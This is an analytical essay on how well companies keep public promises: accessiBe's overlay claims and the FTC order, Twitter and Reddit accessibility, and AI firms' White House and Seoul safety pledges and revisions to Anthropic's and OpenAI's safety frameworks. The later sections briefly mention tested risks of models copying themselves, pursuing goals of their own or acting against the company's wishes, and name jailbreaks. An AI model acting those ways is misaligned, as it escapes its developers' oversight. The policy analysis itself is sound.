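In February 2021, accessiBe (2021), an Israeli company founded three years earlier, announced a goal of "making the entire internet accessible by 2025". It planned to do this with accessWidget, a plug-in that website owners could install with one line of code. Such plug-ins, known as overlays, change how a page behaves for the visitor without permanently changing the site's code.

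accessiBe also made a much more specific promise to customers. It said that accessWidget would meet about 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, and that its AI would take care of the rest within 48 hours. It would then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. A site with fewer than 1,000 pages paid $490 a year.

The company missed its goal for the whole web. In February 2025, WebAIM's scan detected failures on 94.8% of the top million home pages. The scan may miss some of accessWidget's improvements, because visitors sometimes have to turn on a screen reader mode to get them. But the plug-in was on too few sites for this to matter much. accessiBe's home page once claimed about 168,000 customers. Even if all of them had been among the top million sites, about five in six of those sites would not have had the plug-in.

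The FTC examined the promise to customers. The agency said in its complaint that many kinds of websites using accessWidget, including bank, restaurant and medical sites, failed basic WCAG criteria in manual tests. The plug-in described photos of filet mignon and bison filets with phrases such as "brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item". A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. On some sites, keyboard users who entered the search box couldn't get out of it.

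The FTC didn't estimate how often accessWidget failed, and it could have picked unusually bad sites. Its strongest evidence is that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the sites they checked. Because a single error breaks compliance, this finding contradicts the company's advertising, but it doesn't prove that accessWidget was useless.

Michael Hingson, who has been blind since birth, described a good experience with accessiBe's plug-in in *Why I joined the mission of making the entire Internet accessible*, which he wrote on the company's website as its new Chief Vision Officer. He wrote that a page with several barriers became "vastly improved" when he switched on screen reader mode. He later installed the plug-in on his own site and considered the site fully usable. *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) lists press reports from 2021 onwards of other blind users'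 complaints about the product.

Website owners paid for accessWidget, but disabled visitors found out whether it worked. An owner who didn't use a screen reader would have to rely on advice from others. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had paid for some of that advice, including $1,900 to a web design publication for what looked like an independent review. The company approved the text before publication. The review didn't mention the connection until readers complained and the publication added a small note at the end.

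The FTC finalized its order in April 2025. The order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant (FTC, 2025). accessiBe also may not present paid reviews as independent. Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims* reports that the order lasts 20 years. The payment equals about 2,000 yearly subscriptions at the $490 price, and accessiBe says it has tens of thousands of customers, so the advertising restriction may matter more than the money. The announced terms don't require the company to repair any websites.

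In its *FTC Settlement Statement*, accessiBe says that it settled without admitting anything and that the allegations relied on flawed tests and outdated information from 2019 to 2022. In *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, it adds that outside experts couldn't reproduce many of the alleged errors. Websites change, so a later test might well miss an error that was there earlier. The company doesn't answer the point about its own testers in either statement.

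accessiBe also says that no customer has lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support its site's accessibility, and that the FTC didn't dispute its claim to make sites comply with the ADA. The FTC's formal charges were indeed about WCAG and the reviews. But a customer who settles a lawsuit hasn't lost a court case either, even if the settlement was expensive.

The plug-in also didn't fix payment or booking pages on another company's domain, so a blind customer might be able to fill a shopping cart but not pay. AccessiBe mentioned this limit only in less prominent places, such as its terms of service. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case but took no position on whether the law makes a website owner responsible for such outside pages.

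accessiBe is still in business. It now also offers manual testing and custom repairs, although it once advertised a process with no human intervention. In September 2026, accessiBe (2026) launched an AI tool that helps developers with accessibility while they write a site's code.

### Twitter's accessibility teams and Reddit's exemption

accessiBe sold a product to other websites. Twitter promised to improve its own platform after deaf users criticised the voice messages it launched in June 2020 without captions. It had no dedicated accessibility team at the time and relied on employees who volunteered. In September 2020, it announced two teams, one to set accessibility goals across the company and one to work on the product.

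The teams added captions to Twitter's voice messages in 2021. In 2022 they introduced a badge showing that an image had a description, and reminders for people to write one. The image tools matter because users post most of the images on a social network, so the company can't describe them all in advance. WebAIM's scan of home pages is little help in judging whether these tools work.

In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half its staff, including the accessibility team. The image-description tools remained, but features usually need maintenance, and new products need accessibility checks before launch. In January 2023, Twitter blocked outside apps such as Twitterrific, which many blind people used because it worked well with screen readers.

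Twitter kept its promise to set up the teams, but it never said how long they would last. A promise to create a team commits a company to funding it, at least for a while. A promise that every new feature will work with a screen reader would be harder to abandon quietly, because users could still test the features after the team was gone.

Reddit, a discussion forum site, announced in 2023 that it would charge outside apps for access to its data. The developer of Apollo, a popular iPhone app for browsing Reddit, estimated the fees at $20 million a year and shut the app down. Blind users protested because they relied on outside apps to use the site. Reddit then exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps, including RedReader and Dystopia.

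The exemption let those apps keep operating, but blind moderators objected that the apps lacked many of the tools needed to run a forum. They also found Reddit's own mobile app too hard to use with a screen reader, and Reddit promised to improve it. Because the exemption covered only non-commercial apps, it depended on developers willing to maintain them for little income. The exemption cost Reddit little beyond the fees it gave up, whereas making its own app accessible would have required staff and testing.

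### What legal duties have done so far

US federal agencies have long had a legal duty to make their websites accessible, and their current standard is WCAG at level AA. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, home pages with .gov addresses averaged 19.6 errors, 62% fewer than the overall average of 51. Shopping sites averaged 71.2. The law may partly explain this large difference, but government pages also have few advertisements and less need for elaborate design, which may also reduce errors. The .gov group includes state and local governments, whose federal deadlines for meeting WCAG had not yet arrived. Lancaster and Cutmore add that government monitoring has improved public sector sites in the UK.

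In 2024, the US Justice Department adopted a rule requiring state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG level AA. Larger governments originally had until April 2026 and smaller ones until April 2027. *European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports that the department has since moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The rule may already have prompted some governments to start work, but it's too early to judge compliance.

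New Zealand plans to use government contracts to get private companies to make their products accessible. Its draft standard would require agencies to buy only technology that meets accessibility requirements, McSaveney reports. The standard doesn't otherwise apply to private companies. The government expects to publish the final version in early 2027.

Enforcement of accessibility on private US websites depends heavily on lawsuits under the ADA. AudioEye counted 26,253 accessibility lawsuits in 2025, according to Satish M, though the company sells accessibility software and benefits if companies fear being sued. Even if every suit had targeted a different site among WebAIM's top million, fewer than 3% of the sites with detected failures would have faced one. An owner could reasonably consider the risk small, or buy a cheap plug-in hoping to reduce it.

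The European Accessibility Act has applied to many private services, including online shops and consumer banking, since 28 June 2025. Satish M found court cases, warning letters and official checks by November 2026, but no published fines in the enforcement trackers he consulted.

Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) contrasts the new law with the rise in errors in WebAIM's latest scan. But WebAIM ran that scan only eight months after the law took effect, and it covered sites worldwide, many of which the law doesn't affect. A fairer test would compare European shops with similar shops elsewhere, before and after the law. WebAIM's 2025 scan, run four months before the law took effect, provides a rough baseline. Home pages averaged 47.8 errors on .de domains, 53.3 on .fr and 62.2 on .it.

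## AI companies' safety pledges to governments

Accessibility laws give blind customers grounds to sue, even where enforcement is weak, but frontier AI companies made their first major safety promises to a government that had no comparable law to apply. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

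### The eight commitments

The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is short. Companies promised to:

1. test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever has them to run it;
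4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, their limits and their safety tests;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as cancer and climate change.

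Parts of the White House commitments are specific enough to check. The third requires a company to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. Other parts are aspirations, such as a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". No commitment contains an amount or a deadline, and the White House appointed nobody to check compliance. It called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

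Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July version applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. Models already in use in 2023 were therefore exempt. The wording was less clear about later models. If "current" meant July 2023, it soon covered most major releases. If it meant the time of each release, it covered only a model that beat every rival, and a company in second place could release successive models without having to test them. The September version avoided this problem by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

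### Scoring 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the disagreements. Random scoring would have produced about 50% agreement, so the results depend a good deal on judgement.

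The published paper reports an average score of 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, but the company scores it lists average 52.5%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The next table comes from Wang and colleagues' longer preprint, which differs slightly from the published version on a few scores.

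| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The published paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, so the average is at most 21%.

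The 92% score for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies whose models don't generate audio or images got full marks automatically. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way and would have scored 77% instead of 80% without those four indicators. The eight companies whose models do generate audio or images still averaged 84%, the best result for any commitment.

The three indicators for the commitment on society's greatest challenges are research on major public problems, training for students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce met the first two, and no company met the third. Anthropic met none. It offered courses on using its Claude models, but Wang and colleagues did not think the courses were aimed at students or workers in general. Amazon's services for companies that use AI to develop drugs didn't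 count because they were commercial. That is a strict reading, since the pledge didn't require the help to be free.

### One pledge turned into a score

The fourth commitment shows how much scores depend on the scoring rules. Companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who find flaws in a company's software.

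Wang and colleagues made two indicators from this sentence. The first required a company to run a bounty or contest that covered its main AI model and was open to outsiders, and to publish enough detail for people to take part. The second required the company to extend an existing bug bounty to AI.

Adobe had extended its existing programme to Firefly, its image generator, but had not created a new one, so it scored 50%. But the pledge was to do one "or" the other, so Adobe seems to have done everything it promised. Five companies met one of the two indicators, three met both and eight met neither. If meeting either indicator had earned full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

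The scoring could also be too generous. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on this commitment. The companies may have widened their programmes by the end of 2024, but the pledge didn't clearly require it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a bounty excluding many model problems "arguably complies".

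Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the first commitment. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be an early sign of the same danger. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk on that list.

### Undisclosed work and old habits

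A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero, although only the sixth commitment required it to publish anything. This matters most for model weights, because describing security measures in detail can help thieves. The eleven zeros therefore don't show that those companies left their weights unprotected, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

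Companies also earn points for things they would have done anyway. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps them advertise. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the pledges, and scored them once. Unlike King and Lenox's study of chemical firms, theirs has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. It measures only how much of the pledges companies had visibly carried out by the end of 2024.

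### The pledges after Biden

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The voluntary commitments were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that its repeal did not undo them. The White House pages announcing them are now in an archive of historical material.

Some companies still acknowledged the pledges. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, had asked signatories for an update. Amazon replied eight days after Trump took office that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments" (Schrantz, 2025). Google had replied a few days before the inauguration, going through the commitments one by one. The pledge had promised to limit access to model weights and to run a programme to detect thieves on a company's own staff. Google's answer on model weights described its general security framework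 and a new industry coalition, but mentioned neither of these measures.

Whether the pledges still apply is debatable. The companies meant to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and a few states have since passed laws that cover some of those issues. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether these laws are enough to end the pledges.

The government has meanwhile intervened in individual releases. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models over concerns about their hacking abilities. The first commitment included outside testing before release, but in these cases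 the government decided when a model needed it.

### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies made another set of promises, this time to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The others included the US company xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

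The commitments, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeated all eight White House themes in a single sentence. They also added a promise that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below those thresholds.

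The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, so anyone could check whether a company had published its framework by then. The table shows what the original 16 signatories had done, according to the March and December 2025 versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
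| Had only a draft in March, a full version by December | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing by December | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Several companies published their frameworks in the last few days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But it had little effect on companies that missed it. Between March and December, xAI finished its draft, but METR added no new company to its list. Of the four companies that joined the pledge later, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not.

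No government graded the results. The Paris summit also moved away from the earlier summits' tight focus on safety, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog group, graded the 16 companies instead. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge, and gave six of them an F. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft.

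ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the same tracker's findings more favorably, saying that six companies had "fully met" the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. "Fully met" is generous for frameworks that earned at most a B-. The descriptions differ because the pledge said what a framework should contain but not how precise it had to be. A company could include a threshold, as promised, but word it so loosely that nobody could tell when a model had crossed it.

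### The delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card (a document describing a model's abilities and tests) on 16 April and a fuller version later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI.

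Google had initially said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model was generally available. When TIME magazine reported on the letter, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

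The wording of the pledges makes it hard to say who was right. At Seoul, companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses. The White House commitments required reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Neither pledge set a deadline. Google could argue that an experimental release was not yet a significant public one, but that argument is weak, because the public could use the model within days and the experimental label did not make it less capable.

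Google's critics have a better case under the introduction to the White House text. It describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and includes publishing test results in that duty. But the introduction is not one of the eight commitments, and it doesn't clearly require companies to publish the results before they release the product.

The Seoul pledge on outside involvement is even easier to satisfy. Companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

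Google probably didn't violate the wording of either pledge by publishing late. But people outside the company could use the model for three weeks before they could read its safety test results, and that is when a report would have been most useful. A promise to publish the report by the first day anyone outside the company could use the model would have set a clear deadline. Google would then have had to either delay the release or admit that it had broken its promise.

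### Report cards in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most prominent current scorecard, covers more than pledges to governments. For the index, published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public documents, and the institute also sent each company a survey. The grades below include two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for keeping control of extremely capable AI.

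| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | No |
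| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety more seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to reward. Part of the gap may therefore reflect openness rather than safety, much as silence lowered the White House signatories' scores.

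Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned a UN conference about AI that same week. Reviewers with these views may well set a high bar, so little can be concluded from the fact that no company got an A. Strict grading would affect the ranking less, because the same people graded every company. The ranking also broadly matches the earlier results. Anthropic came first with The Midas Project too, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three highest scores for the White House commitments. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three projects relied largely on what the companies had published.

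Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models such as its own. Anyone can download and run these models independently, so businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also warned against letting "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Its point about open models is a fair objection to indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework ten months after the Seoul deadline, since Meta had also released open models and wrote one.

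The grades are also a poor guide to choosing a product because, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out, they don't certify how safely any individual model behaves in use. A company could write excellent policies and still release a model that gives dangerous advice, or the reverse.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached set danger thresholds. All four had promised at Seoul to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. But the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds and said the company's approach "may evolve", as long as it explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore loosen its framework and still claim to be keeping its promise to governments.

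## AI companies' own safety policies and how they changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their own safety frameworks, and they publish dated versions, so anyone can compare the texts. In 2023, OpenAI also made a separate, unusually specific promise, with a number, a deadline and a purpose.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company set a goal of solving the problem within four years and said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period. Compute here means the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

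OpenAI did not explain how to calculate the 20%. A source familiar with the team said it never learned which of several interpretations was right (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table shows three interpretations the source mentioned. It uses an invented figure of 100 units of work a year for the capacity of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
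|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Very little at first, most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

If most of the computing power could come at the end, nobody could say before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. All three readings also base the amount on what OpenAI had in 2023. If its capacity had grown tenfold by the fourth year, even 20 units would be only 2% of the total. Philadelphia's minimum of 70 vans similarly becomes a smaller share as the fleet grows.

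OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and that executives had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

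The six people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Their account is damaging, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise under every interpretation. If the promise meant 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4 of its 20 units by May 2024. OpenAI could have settled the matter by explaining which interpretation it intended and how much the team had received, but it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

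OpenAI's leaders defended the reorganisation more than they defended the numbers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. That could help safety researchers influence the models OpenAI releases, but it also makes their share of computing power harder to measure.

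Five US senators then asked OpenAI what it was doing to honor its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. OpenAI replied at the end of July 2024 that it would uphold the pledge over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The next day, Altman described the pledge as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

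Altman's version of the promise is broader than the original. OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so closing one team did not in itself break the promise. But it also said the new work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If "safety efforts" include that existing work, OpenAI could reach 20% without doing much of the research it had promised.

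To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it has since gone to this research. OpenAI didn't promise to publish either figure. The public learned of the alleged shortfall only because employees risked talking to a reporter.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The policy consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it with stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered its models at the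 time, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones.

Anthropic also promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it has since changed that promise twice. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which the company wrote for the British government's 2023 AI summit, called the original promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its safety policy.

| Versions | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | Exceptions and limits |
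|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | When it could not meet the safety requirements for its next models | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | When it lacked safeguards that would keep risks acceptable | It could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
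| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | When it is clearly ahead of its rivals, or when all rivals with comparable models have strong safeguards | Covers only models that can greatly speed up AI research |

The exception in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy already made the promise depend on what rivals did. But the exception was in a footnote, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people therefore thought the promise was firmer than it was, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

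The 2026 wording doesn't require Anthropic to delay if it is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless, because it isn't clearly ahead and not all of its rivals have strong safeguards. A promise to stop would be most valuable in such a race, because the pressure to cut corners is greatest, but a company that stopped alone would also achieve the least. Since April, Anthropic has said in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which commits it to very little.

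Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for the change, starting with the argument that total risk depends on all developers. It says that if one company paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

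Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its danger thresholds had been much harder to apply than expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone, since RAND, a research institute, considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

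Williams and Freund report another argument from Anthropic's side. If crossing a threshold means a costly pause, a company has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it, so removing the pause requirement could make its risk assessments more honest. The argument has some force, but it applies to almost any rule with consequences. New York dealt with a similar problem in ride-hailing by having the regulator, not Uber, decide whether the company had met its waiting-time target.

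Under the revision, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. But the old policy would have required stronger security against theft by governments for more capable models, and the revision changed this to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also introduced regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

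Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They also pointed out that Anthropic could have made some promises on its own that would have burdened it little, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Rivals' lack of cooperation doesn't explain why it made no such promises.

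### OpenAI's rule about rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The framework sorted risks into levels, and OpenAI promised not to release any model above "medium risk". OpenAI replaced that rule on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

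The new treatment of high-risk models may be partly a change of labels, since a model that is high risk without safeguards could be medium risk with them. The rule about rivals matters more because it lets OpenAI change its limit in response to another company's decision, so the least careful developer could influence what OpenAI considers acceptable. OpenAI could reply that withholding a model protects nobody if people can get the same capabilities elsewhere. That argument is weaker if the other model is only similar, and a second release can still make dangerous capabilities cheaper or easier to use.

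OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the old and new versions, agreed that the new structure was more sensible and welcomed the added material on models that might act against the company's wishes while being used internally. But it found no clear standard for how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

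The highest risk level became relevant sooner than OpenAI may have expected. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was preparing for release, and it announced this the next day (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). The announcement shows that the framework could still produce an unwelcome finding. Whether the framework also constrained OpenAI depends on the safeguards the company required before release, and on whether it used a rival's model as a reason to require fewer.

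### Learning from experience or lowering the bar

Companies have good reasons to revise safety policies. When they wrote the first ones in 2023, they were guessing about models that didn't exist yet, so some of the rules were bound to be useless or impossible to follow. But a company that is about to break a rule also has a reason to revise it, and can usually find a respectable explanation for the change.

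To tell these motives apart, it helps to know whether the company changed the rule before or after the point where the rule would have restricted what it could do, and whether it told the public that it was promising less.

| Change | Timing | How the company presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests its models every six months instead of every three (October 2024) | After it had missed the old limit by three days | Admitted the delay and said it wanted to avoid rushed tests |
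| Anthropic drops its promise to define each new safety level in advance (March 2025) | Two months before it activated ASL-3 | As "more practical and sensible" |
| OpenAI allows itself to match a rival's critical-risk release (April 2025) | 16 months before it could not rule out a critical risk | As part of "stronger requirements" |
| Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | In the month it activated ASL-3 | As a "minor revision" |
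| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause (February 2026) | Before it reached the higher levels, by its own account | As "more realistic" commitments |

Several of these changes came shortly before the old rule would have mattered, though none clearly came after a company had crossed a danger threshold. The clearest case is Anthropic's 2023 promise to define safety levels in advance, which committed it to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025 and activated ASL-3 that May. In February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined", so it would probably have broken the promise when it activated ASL-3, had the promise still applied.

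The narrower security standard is easier to defend. ASL-3 had always excluded from its scope the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign government. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal the model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month the standard took effect, so it should expect outsiders to wonder whether it could have met the old one.

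The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop the pause promise is also awkward. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress.

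Anthropic has since adjusted that higher threshold. In April 2026, the threshold compared the pace of AI progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded cases in which progress is much faster than it would be without AI tools but no faster than before. For example, if AI progress held steady but would have slowed to half that rate without AI tools, then on a plain reading it would have met the test for the pace of progress in April but not in July.

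Anthropic published the change in a log and explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration rather than a steady rate. That aim is reasonable, but the company's remaining promises to delay take effect only when the threshold is crossed, so the revision made it less likely that Anthropic would have to keep them.

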